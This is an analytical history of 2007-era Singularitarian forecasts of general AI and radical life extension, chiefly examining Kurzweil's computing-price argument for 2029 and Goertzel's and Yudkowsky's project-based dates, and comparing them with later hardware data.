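# Singularitarian forecasts of general AI and radical life extension around 2007, and how they turned out

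## Who was forecasting what around 2007

Around 2007, a small circle of technologists, writers and campaigners publicly predicted when artificial intelligence would become as capable as a person and when medicine would add years to people's lives faster than they lived them. Some of the dates were less than a decade away, others were around 2030, and several came with conditions, usually about money or effort. The most committed members of the circle used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who expects a "singularity" and works to bring it about safely or soon.

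### The terms

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word singularity into the discussion. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a February 2007 talk, Vinge (2007) defined it as the event in which people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He wrote that what comes afterwards is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The term comes from physics. China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) explained that the laws of physics stop making sense at the centre of a black hole, and that futurists saw information technology heading for a comparable point.

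Others used the word "singularity" differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute, the organisation at the centre of the circle, sorted the usage into three schools (Yudkowsky 2007). The "Accelerating Change" school, that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress along smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's "Event Horizon" is the claim that we cannot predict what a superhuman mind would do, because we would have to be at least that smart ourselves. The "Intelligence Explosion", an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good that Yudkowsky shared, is that a mind that can improve minds gets better at improving them, so progress accelerates beyond the human pace.

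Yudkowsky thought that the mild versions of these ideas supported one another and that the strong versions clashed. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Vinge's view that nobody can see that far ahead and Good's view that the trend would steepen long before then. Only Kurzweil's school claimed that the curves could be used to predict dates. People blurred these distinctions in ordinary conversation. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reported that most AI-minded people used "singularity" as shorthand for the moment when an AI passes human intelligence in some obvious and important way.

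General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do the range of intellectual work a person can do, rather than one task such as chess. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for the term in a 2007 paper. According to a digest of the paper at CogSci Summaries, he preferred it to "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had already used in another sense, and to "human-level AI", because the human level is hard to define and humans may not have the smartest minds. Anne Corwin, an engineer who wrote up the 2007 Singularity Summit, doubted that the idea of generality was clear, because people's own abilities are uneven. In *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007) noted that most sighted people tell red from blue at once, while very few can name a musical note without a reference tone.

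Radical life extension means lengthening healthy life far beyond the present maximum of about 120 years. According to the concept of longevity escape velocity, this does not require a finished cure for ageing, as long as medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. A woman expected to live 30 more years would then still have at least 30 left a year later, and her expected date of death would keep receding. Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, was the idea's chief advocate. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), was to repair seven kinds of age-related damage.

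Advocates linked general AI to radical life extension because an AI able to do science could also do medical research. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported for the magazine *Reason* that Peter Voss, founder of the company Adaptive A.I., asked the audience at the 2007 summit to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 scientists with doctorates working on ageing around the clock. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, described a more exotic version, held by people who expected the first superhuman AI to work out how to copy a human mind into a computer, so that anyone who lived until then need never die.

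Kurzweil, by contrast, expected radical life extension before general AI. In July 2007 he told an audience that in under 15 years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year each year. That meant before mid-2022, about seven years before his date for general AI, so his life-extension forecast did not depend on general AI doing the research. Vinge favoured longer lives for a reason unrelated to AI. He argued that people who expect to be around in 500 years will take better care of the long term.

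### The institute, the meetings and the ventures

In July 2000, Yudkowsky and others founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Bailey, its chief goal was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006 and its second at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. Emerson (2007) wrote in the institute's invitation, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, that it had kept the ticket price to $50 to draw a large audience. About 600 people came.

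Not all the speakers at the 2007 Singularity Summit were believers. The programme listed Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. Mediamatic's notice, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), acknowledged that people had been making similar claims for 50 years. One attendee's blog post, *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), reported that there was no general agreement on whether a singularity would happen, when it would happen, or whether it would do good or harm.

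The TransVision conferences served the wider transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Kurzweil gave a keynote at the Chicago meeting in July 2007, and his remark about life expectancy comes from the notes in Cannon (2007), *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil*. Goertzel's company, Novamente, was trying to build general AI through animated characters in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where they would begin much like babies or pets and learn from the people who played with them. De Grey and the entrepreneur David Gobel had founded the Methuselah Foundation to promote research on ageing. The AI and longevity groups shared some members, including Corwin, who reported on the AI summit and was active in the longevity movement through the Methuselah Foundation.

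### The dates

The forecasts in the table were made, or still stood, around 2007. Kurzweil's date of 2029 comes from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he reached it mostly by extrapolating trends in computer hardware, according to the *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts. Vinge gave his range in a 1993 essay. He gave no dates in the 2007 talk, but he repeated the range and stood by it in the notes for a July 2010 lecture (Vinge 2010).

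Yudkowsky's date of 2010 comes from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a strategy document to which he soon added a note saying that much of it had become obsolete with the founding of the institute. The table includes the date because people kept quoting it. Goertzel's date comes from the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He recalled the talk at the 2009 summit, and The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the hall that he said seven years were left. The figures for Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, come from *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), a blog post that relayed them in December 2009.

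| Forecaster | When said | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 (earlier than 2007); repeated 2010 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Would be surprised before 2005 or after 2030 | No global catastrophe first |
| Yudkowsky | January 2000 (earlier) | A self-improving AI that goes on to exceed human intelligence | Target of 2010, with 2005 preferable | An early start on the project |
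| Kurzweil | 2005 (earlier); repeated 2007 | General AI | 2029 | None; assumes that computing keeps its pace |
| Kurzweil | July 2007, in the notes of Cannon | Life expectancy grows by over a year per year | Before mid-2022 | None |
| de Grey | Mid-2000s (earlier) | Treatments good enough for longevity escape velocity | Roughly even odds within about 25 years | Adequate research funding |
| Goertzel | 2006 (earlier) | A "positive singularity" | About 2016 | "If we really tried" |
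| Voss | September 2007, as reported by Bailey | General AI | "Almost certainly" before late 2017, "quite likely" before late 2012 | None |
| Legg | By December 2009 (later) | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028, with 90% confidence in 2018 to 2036 | No disaster on the scale of a nuclear war (stated in 2011) |

The third column lists different kinds of events. A program that improves its own design might start well below human level, and general AI could arrive without the good outcome for people that a "positive singularity" requires. In 2007, Kelly collected every singularity forecast he could find and put the average at about 2040, but that average means little because it mixes forecasts of different events.

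### Four kinds of forecast

The dates also differ in what their authors were claiming, and that decides how one can mark them.

Kurzweil flatly predicted that general AI would exist by 2029. Judging the forecast requires only a definition of general AI and the date. He could be proved right early, but he can't be proved wrong until 2029 is over. As of late 2026, the forecast is still open.

Yudkowsky's 2010 was a target date, and he wrote in the plan itself that it was "not the most likely date". He had picked it as the probable deadline for building AI before other, more destructive technologies arrived, above all nanotechnology. The project missed its target, since 2010 passed without such an AI, but this does not show that he held a false belief about when AI would come. One can fairly test the reasoning behind the target, including whether a nanotechnological danger really was due around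 2010 and whether the plan was ever adequate to the task.

Goertzel's ten-year forecast depended on the world "really trying", so that condition has to be checked first. If the world did not really try, he was neither right nor wrong. That is fair to the forecaster, but it leaves a loophole, since anyone can say after a failure that the effort fell short. "Really tried" is also vague, which makes the forecast hard to judge. A conditional forecast is most useful when the forecaster says beforehand what would meet the condition, such as a sum of money or a number of staff.

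Legg gave a probability distribution over many years. He put 90% on human-level AI arriving between 2018 and 2036, which left 10% for everything outside that interval, so an arrival in 2040 would count against his forecast without refuting it. Such forecasts are usually judged with a scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened, and a score nearer zero is better. Legg gets ln 0.9, or about −0.11, if human-level AI arrives inside his interval, and ln 0.1, or about −2.30, if it does not. Someone who gave the same interval 50% would get about −0.69 either way. Compared with that forecaster, Legg gains modestly if he is right and loses a good deal more if he is wrong. We would need many forecasts from Legg, not just one, to judge whether 90% was the right number.

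Vinge's range falls between these types. "I'll be surprised" expresses confidence without giving a number, so we can check whether the event fell inside the range but cannot score the forecast.

### What they said about work

Few of these forecasters gave a separate date for the automation of jobs; they mostly assumed that it would come with general AI. That assumption dates back at least to 1965, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (a forecast listed in the *Timeline of AI timelines*). At the 2007 summit Voss spoke of lower costs, better and safer products and an end to poverty in developing countries. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 was more specific about where automation would begin. He wanted to sell AI first as a quiet aid to programmers that would find bugs and cut the cost of writing software, and he called source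 code the natural domain of AI.

Barney Pell, whose company Powerset was building a search engine meant to understand ordinary sentences, proposed the most usable marker of progress. Corwin reports that Pell would count it as significant progress towards general AI if a machine could do the sort of work employers usually give to high-school students, though he offered no definition of intelligence. Observers can check that marker against the labour market, unlike "surpassing human intelligence". Pell also acknowledged that work on general AI had so far achieved practically nothing and that companies had good commercial reasons to stay with narrow products.

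He then said that the AI research community agreed that such a machine would probably exist within 100 years. That figure is an outer limit, and he attributed it to the field at large rather than to the people in the hall, so it doesn't show how many of them expected AI within ten years. Few of them seem to have expected it that soon, since the summit's publicity referred to "a few decades" and Bailey presented Voss as an outlier even beside Kurzweil. Forecasts outside the movement were later still. In a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, which AI Impacts summarises, 41% of respondents thought that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than 50 years.

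Sam Adams, an IBM engineer, told the summit about Joshua Blue, his project to build a machine with the abilities of a three-year-old child. IBM had put the project on hold, and Adams said he would rather wait for better hardware even if the company funded it in full.

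## Kurzweil's forecast: general AI by 2029 from the growth of computing power

Kurzweil calculated his date for general AI from the falling price of computing. The brain does a finite amount of computing, so he reasoned that $1,000 would eventually buy as much computing as one brain does. He then allowed about a decade for scientists to work out how the brain is organised and copy it in software. He concluded that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it in text cannot tell it from a person. If the price of computing kept falling after that, the singularity, in his sense, would come in 2045. He set out the steps in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and at greater length in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

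### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured as the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On his scale, exponential growth at a constant rate would make a straight line, but his line curved upwards because the growth was speeding up. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling about once a year.

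Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that record. The earlier part covers electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off and was replaced by the next. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. Because his forecast already assumes that Moore's law will end, a critic has to argue that no successor will arrive in time.

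He explained the upward curve by feedback. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. He then let spending on computing grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate itself rise, and he called the result double exponential growth. There is a slip in his algebra at this point, since the formula he derived has the square of time in the exponent and so grows more slowly than a double exponential. The curve he fitted to his 49 machines is a true double exponential:

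calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The exponent rises to about 16.0 for 2023 and about 16.4 for 2024. Between those years, the curve crosses 2 × 10¹⁶ (20,000 trillion) calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for one human brain. Reaching that level from the 2000 figure takes about 23 doublings in 24 years.

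The model fits the past data well, but that is little evidence that the feedback will continue. Engineers might find each improvement harder than the last, and then knowledge would grow more slowly than the model assumes. The critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as offering the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. A curve fitted to 49 past machines cannot prove that, but extending it gives a testable prediction that doubling times will keep shrinking.

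### How much computing a brain does

In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and by 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

By 2005 he preferred to start from parts of the brain whose work engineers had already imitated, and to scale up. Kurzweil gave three such estimates:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec reckoned that the retina's image-processing layer detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that each detection takes a computer about 100 instructions. That makes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole.
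- Lloyd Watts, who built software models of hearing, needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so this too comes to about 10¹⁴.
- A simulation at the University of Texas of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, took about 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons.

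Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ calculations a second to be safe. All these figures are for reproducing what a brain region does, without simulating every cell in it. He compared this to implantable devices, then in testing, that regulate insulin as a pancreas does without modelling each of its cells. Copying a particular person's memories and personality would need more detail. For that he estimated about 10¹⁶ signals a second across the brain's connections and 1,000 calculations for each signal, or 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which he treated as an upper bound.

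Kurzweil took the agreement between the three estimates as support for them, but it supports them less than it seems to because they share a method. Each starts with a region that handles sight, hearing or movement and assumes that the rest of the brain needs the same amount of computing per gram or per neuron. Nobody had a working model of the regions used for reasoning or language. If those regions need more, all three estimates are too low.

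### The year in which $1,000 buys a brain

In 2005 a personal computer could perform a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, and Kurzweil projected from his chart that one would perform 10¹⁶ by 2025. That is a ten-million-fold increase, or about 23 doublings in 20 years, one every ten months.

He then brought the date forward to about 2020 for two reasons. Much of the brain's work is repetitive, and chips designed for one repetitive job can be a thousand times better value than general-purpose ones, which he thought would save eight years. He also pointed out that at least 99% of the computing capacity on the internet sat idle, so anyone who could borrow it would gain another factor of 100 or 1,000. Applied in full, the two arguments would have put the date around 2010, so he was discounting them heavily. The argument from idle computers is weaker, because someone else has paid for those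 machines and there are not enough of them for every owner of a $1,000 computer to borrow hundreds. AI companies did go on to use specialised chips.

The essay and the book give these dates:

| | 2001 essay | 2005 book |
|---|---|---|
| One brain, in calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| A supercomputer matches one brain | By 2010 | Early 2010s |
| $1,000 of computing matches one brain | About 2023 from the formula; "around 2020" elsewhere in the essay | 2025 on the chart; about 2020 with special chips and borrowed capacity |
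| $1,000 of computing matches all living human brains | About 2049 | Mid-2040s in one passage, 2050 in another |

The differences are small, but they are not all in the same direction. Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power between 2001 and 2005, which should have made the $1,000 date a year earlier. Instead, the date on the curve became two years later. The round figure of 2020 did not change, and he repeated it in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

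### If the brain estimate is wrong

Kurzweil argued that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter, since exponential growth would soon make up for them. Fortune reported him telling an audience that doubling every year means multiplying by 1,000 in ten years. His arithmetic is right, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a brain needs 1,000 times more computing than he thought, about ten more doublings would be enough. How long they take depends on the doubling time, which his critics have more room to dispute than he allowed.

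| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings needed | Delay according to Kurzweil (2005) | Delay at one doubling a year | Delay at one doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 10 | 8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1 million times too low | 20 | 15 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 1 billion times too low | 30 | 21 years | 30 years | 75 years |

Kurzweil's delays are shorter than annual doubling would give because he expected doubling times to keep shrinking. His estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, that range adds about 17 years of uncertainty, which might be acceptable in a forecast, but if doubling takes two and a half years, the uncertainty exceeds 40 years and is too wide to identify a particular decade.

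### The measured price of computing

The doubling time for computing power per dollar did not keep shrinking. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research organisation Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the kind of chip on which developers later trained most AI systems. They found that the number of 32-bit operations per second a dollar bought had doubled about every two and a half years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated a similar pace for AI hardware, about 30% a year at any one level of precision.

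A rough comparison of two graphics cards gives a similar result. In late 2006 Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX cost about $600 and performed about 345 billion 32-bit operations a second. The GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performed about 105 trillion. Operations per second per dollar therefore rose 90-fold in 18 years, doubling every 2.8 years. Yearly doubling would have increased them more than 250,000-fold.

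The RTX 5090 came out in the year for which Kurzweil's chart showed 10¹⁶. Whether it comes close to that figure depends on what counts as a calculation. A 32-bit operation uses numbers with about seven decimal digits of precision, while a 4-bit operation uses numbers that can take only sixteen values, which is crude but often good enough for running a trained neural network. Nvidia's highest figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

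| Operation counted | Per second for $1,000 in 2025 | Shortfall against 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | About 5 × 10¹³ | 190-fold |
| 4-bit | About 8 × 10¹⁴ | 12-fold |
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | About 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |

These are list prices for the graphics card alone. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would cut each shortfall by about two-fifths.

The low-precision row is closer to what Kurzweil was counting than the 32-bit row. In 2001 he said that his projections from 2000 onwards counted the simple calculations made at the connections of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The hardware forecast missed by roughly a factor of ten if calculations are counted his way, and by a factor of between 100 and 200 if they are counted the conventional way. At the measured pace, the larger gap would take until the 2040s to close. If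 Moravec's lower figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain is right, $1,000 of hardware passed that level some time ago, at least in 4-bit operations.

His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. The 2005 book expected them to reach 10¹⁶ operations a second "early in the next decade", and Japan's K computer passed that speed in November 2011, in high-precision arithmetic. But supercomputers can grow because more money is spent on them, so this is weaker evidence about price-performance.

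It also shows why the $1,000 threshold matters less than Kurzweil's argument makes it seem. A 190-fold shortfall means that 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $190,000 in 2025 instead of $1,000. A company trying to build general AI can easily afford that. The price determines how many people can afford such a machine, but has little to do with whether anyone can build the first one. Kurzweil could therefore be badly wrong about the price of hardware and still be right that general AI will arrive by 2029.

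The computation used in AI did grow fast, mostly because companies spent more on it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, far faster than the price of computation fell. In Kurzweil's model, rising spending makes prices fall faster. Spending did rise enormously, but prices fell more slowly than before.

### From hardware to software

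In both texts, Kurzweil called powerful enough hardware necessary but not sufficient for general AI. In the book he allowed about a decade longer for the software than for the hardware, which puts general AI in 2029 or 2030 rather than 2020. His date therefore depends on that extra decade as much as on the price of computing.

Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, which meant finding out how its parts work and building programs that do the same. His chief evidence was the improvement in brain scanners, whose resolution by volume was, by his figures, doubling about every twelve months. A machine at Texas A&M University could already scan an entire mouse brain, in slices, at a resolution of 250 nanometres in a month. He also argued that the brain is simpler to copy than it looks. It has several hundred specialised regions, and the cerebellum repeats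 one basic wiring pattern billions of times. A region's function may be easier to describe than the chemistry of a single neuron in it, just as one can describe a computer's instructions without describing the physics of its transistors.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument, notes that Kurzweil showed scanning and modelling were growing exponentially "in some sense", but never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. He could project a date for hardware because he had a growth rate for calculations per second and a target of 10¹⁶. He could not do the same for software, because he had only the rate at which data accumulated, and nobody knew how much data or how good a model would be enough.

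The dates in Kurzweil's 2001 essay also fit together awkwardly. He wrote that the most practical way to capture every important detail of a brain would be to scan it from the inside, with billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, and he expected that technology by 2030. The best data would then have arrived just after the software that was supposed to be built from it. Scans of frozen brains, or coarser models, might have filled the gap, but he did not show that they would be enough.

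Progress in AI over the following two decades came mainly from training artificial neural networks on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and relied little on brain scans. These networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which adjusts the strength of each connection a little after every error. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil called backpropagation useful for recognising patterns but not a feasible account of how real brains learn. In the 2001 essay he had also listed another path, which was to train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's books, magazines and journals. He expected machines to be able to do this by the second decade of the century. That short passage describes what happened later much better than the long chapters on the brain do. He deserves some credit for it, but he did not derive the date of 2029 from it.

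### McDermott's objection and Goertzel's reply

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's case in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. According to CogSci Summaries, he objected that Kurzweil had given no proof that an AI singularity was on its way. He held that even if we successfully scanned a brain into a computer, we would still not understand human intelligence. He also thought it unrealistic to expect machines to keep improving their own abilities without limit.

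Goertzel replied in the same journal in 2007. He wanted Kurzweil's conclusion to be true but did not much like his confidence. He described Kurzweil's route as a series of steps: scan human brains, build working emulations of them, study the emulations, and use the results to design an AI that can improve itself. This partly answers McDermott's point about understanding, because an emulation would be far easier to experiment on than a living brain. Researchers could stop it, copy it and change one part at a time. That is a reason to expect understanding eventually, but not a basis for predicting when.

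Goertzel also argued that general AI need not wait for brain emulation. He thought his virtual-world characters might become intelligent before anyone had emulated a whole brain. One example was a talking parrot that would learn language from thousands of human players and have a built-in motive to use words correctly.

He conceded that long-range prediction of general AI is so uncertain that experts would do better to work out a range of scenarios, including steady incremental progress and dead ends in which general AI does not arrive. He wanted Kurzweil to put confidence intervals on his dates, because people tend to be overconfident. He preferred Vinge's emphasis on how little we can know. He still regarded the singularity as a serious hypothesis and said that general AI might be achievable within our lifetimes.

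McDermott's complaint about the lack of proof has held up best. Kurzweil's argument is weakest on software, because a reader in 2005 could not have worked out from the growth of computing power whether the software would take ten years or thirty. If general AI arrived in 2029, Kurzweil's date would be right, but that step in his argument would still be unsupported. McDermott's objection does not show that the date is wrong, only that the argument does not support it.

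The objection about understanding is now a much weaker reason to doubt that AI would progress. Engineers build capable systems without a theory of human intelligence, and they only partly understand the networks they train. McDermott may well have been right that scanning a brain would not explain it, but an explanation turned out to be less necessary than he or Kurzweil supposed. Goertzel was right that there were routes other than brain emulation, although the systems that succeeded learned mostly from stored text, not from playing with people in virtual worlds.

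As for limits on self-improvement, that objection concerns 2045 and leaves 2029 alone.

### Why 2045

Kurzweil dated the singularity with a second calculation, which compares machines with all of humanity. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the capacity of ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He did not call this the singularity, because it would not yet profoundly expand our intelligence. He chose 2045 because, by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines would provide 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

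The price assumptions here are much stronger than those behind the 2029 forecast. Going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s requires 30 doublings in about 14 years, or one every five or six months. Kurzweil said special chips and borrowed capacity might raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, but even then the price would have to halve about every eight months. His 2001 formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ for 2045, some 40 times too little. At the measured pace of one doubling every two and a half years, 30 doublings would take 75 years.

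The threshold is arbitrary as well. AI Impacts asked why reaching a billion times human capacity should count as a profound and disruptive change if equalling all of humanity, in the early 2030s, should not. It suggested that the threshold makes some sense as the latest date by which something disruptive should have happened. It also noted that Kurzweil compared all living brains with the machines built in one year, when he should have counted all the machines then in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

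The gap between general AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 is harder to explain. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that a computer which reaches human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", because machines can share what they learn and work much faster than neurons. If so, the singularity should follow soon after 2029, and the smooth price curve he extended to 2045 would run into years when people no longer designed the computers. Yudkowsky made this objection to extended trend lines in general. Kurzweil could answer that he defined the singularity by the size of the change and not by when it began. That would make his definition consistent, but 2045 would be a less interesting date, since most of what people fear or hope for would have happened earlier.

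Kurzweil had an answer to McDermott on physical limits. He cited a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Even a much more modest design that gives off little heat might reach 10⁴². Physics therefore leaves ample room above 10²⁶. But the obstacles by 2045 are more likely to be cost, energy and the difficulty of making chips, which Lloyd's calculation doesn't address.

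### Whether the milestone has changed

The publisher's note to one of Kurzweil's later books traces his 2029 date to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and then to his 2005 book. He was sometimes less exact. Notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, record a talk he gave to AI researchers in July 2006 on why we can be confident of AI able to pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century, which would mean by 2031. The 2008 printing of his *Scientific American* article also says "within a quarter of a century", which would mean by 2033, but gives 2029 for the software a few lines later. He also has a bet on the Turing test for 2029. In June 2024 he told the *Observer* that he had been consistent and that 2029 still stood, and *Machines of Loving Grace* gave it as his date in September 2025.

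Kurzweil has been less consistent about what is supposed to happen in 2029. In the 2005 book, a machine would pass the Turing test, which he took as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. A text conversation can test a lot, but it cannot show whether a machine can tie a shoelace, an example that came up in the 2006 talk as something machines still could not be told to do. Elsewhere he set a broader standard, which in 2001 included artistic ability, the right response to emotion and "physically moving through the world" as parts of human levels of intelligence. The 2008 article has a similar list. In the wording quoted in 2025, an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

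A program that fools judges in conversation but cannot run a laboratory or repair a boiler would meet the first of these standards and fail the last. It was reasonable to treat them as one in 2005, since many people assumed that only a machine with the full range of human abilities could sustain a long conversation. That assumption is now hard to defend, because language models converse far better than robots handle objects.

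In the *Observer* interview, Kurzweil said general AI means doing everything any human can do, and doing it better, which is a stricter standard than the 2005 test. He also loosened the deadline, saying that AI would match the most skilled people in most respects by 2029 but might need a few more years for things such as prize-winning screenplays. If AI falls short in some skills at the end of 2029, he can say that he allowed for it.

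Kurzweil has also lowered his forecast for 2045, from a billionfold increase in intelligence in the book to a millionfold in the interview. By his own reckoning, a factor of a thousand corresponds to about eight years of progress, so his target for the same date is now noticeably easier to meet.

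## Goertzel and Yudkowsky: dates that depended on a funded project

Kurzweil expected brain research to supply the software for general AI. Goertzel and Yudkowsky thought programmers could design it themselves, and each had a design in mind. They based their dates on estimates of how long a project would take, so the dates depended on whether the design was sound and whether anyone would pay for the work.

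### "If we really, really try"

Goertzel's talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)" relied on two analogies. The first was a story about George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley who arrived late for a statistics class in 1939 and copied two problems from the blackboard. He thought they were homework and solved them, and only later learned that they were well-known unsolved problems. Goertzel concluded that AI researchers might get much further if they stopped assuming that general AI was out of reach. The second analogy was the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb in about three years once the American government decided to pay for one.

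Both analogies imply that what AI lacked was effort. But Dantzig's problems were precisely stated, and any statistician could check his answers. The bomb's designers could measure nuclear fission in a laboratory and calculate roughly how much uranium they would need. Goertzel had no comparable way to measure how far his design was from working, so he could not know whether more money would bring success or only more failures.

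The ten years ran from 2006. A 2010 essay by Goertzel gives both 2006 and 2007 for the talk, but his remark in 2009, reported by The New Atlantis, that seven years were left fits only 2006. In 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had given several such talks, which may explain the two dates. By then he remembered the talk's title as promising human-level AI in ten years, a smaller claim than a positive singularity.

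### A date for each route

Goertzel (2007), a talk printed in a journal of the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, gives different dates for different ways of building general AI. If engineers had to learn how the brain works and imitate it, Goertzel expected general AI around 2040, eleven years later than Kurzweil's date for much the same route, because nobody understood the higher levels of thought. If they took only general ideas from cognitive science and wrote their own algorithms, he thought 2020 quite possible, given "a concerted effort" to fund the work, which he said was not happening. He said his own system, Novamente, could reach general AI in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". The talk was printed in early 2007 and dates a May 2006 workshop to "this past May", so those five years ended by early 2012.

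He was open about how rough these figures were. He joked that 2020 had a nice ring to it, gave no reasoning for it, and remarked that even Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take. Software projects rarely keep to a schedule that assumes everything goes right. The ten-year talk, from about the same time, implied 2016 instead of 2020 on a condition that sounds much the same.

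Goertzel thought that imitating the brain was slow but sure, since a machine that did everything a brain does would have to be intelligent. He preferred the gamble of designing a mind from scratch, which would not require waiting for neuroscience, although "maybe the designs we think of will fail". Someone can reasonably work on a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, so we can infer little from his choice about how likely he thought the 2020 date was.

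### The design

Goertzel thought a mind needs several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. At the 2009 summit he listed memory for skills, events, sensations, facts and goals, and proposed to keep them all in one store. In Novamente and its successor, OpenCog, the store is a network of nodes and links. A link might record that balls roll, with one number for how often this holds and another for how much evidence supports it. A logic program combines links to reach new conclusions. An evolutionary program learns skills by trying many small procedures, keeping the best and varying them. Another program directs the system's attention to whatever matters at the moment.

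Suppose a teacher wants the system's animated character to fetch a ball. Even a short procedure has far too many variants for the evolutionary program to test at random. The logic program can rule out most of them using what the system already knows, such as that the character must pick up a ball before carrying it. Once the character succeeds, the system adds the new skill to the store, and the logic program can reason about it too. Goertzel called this mutual help "cognitive synergy". He argued that each method alone would face too many possibilities to search, but that together they could manage.

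The store can also hold descriptions of the system's own procedures and how well they worked. Goertzel considered this essential because he counted self-reflection as part of general intelligence. He judged that the neural networks of the time, which were good at recognising patterns, could not provide self-reflection without other components.

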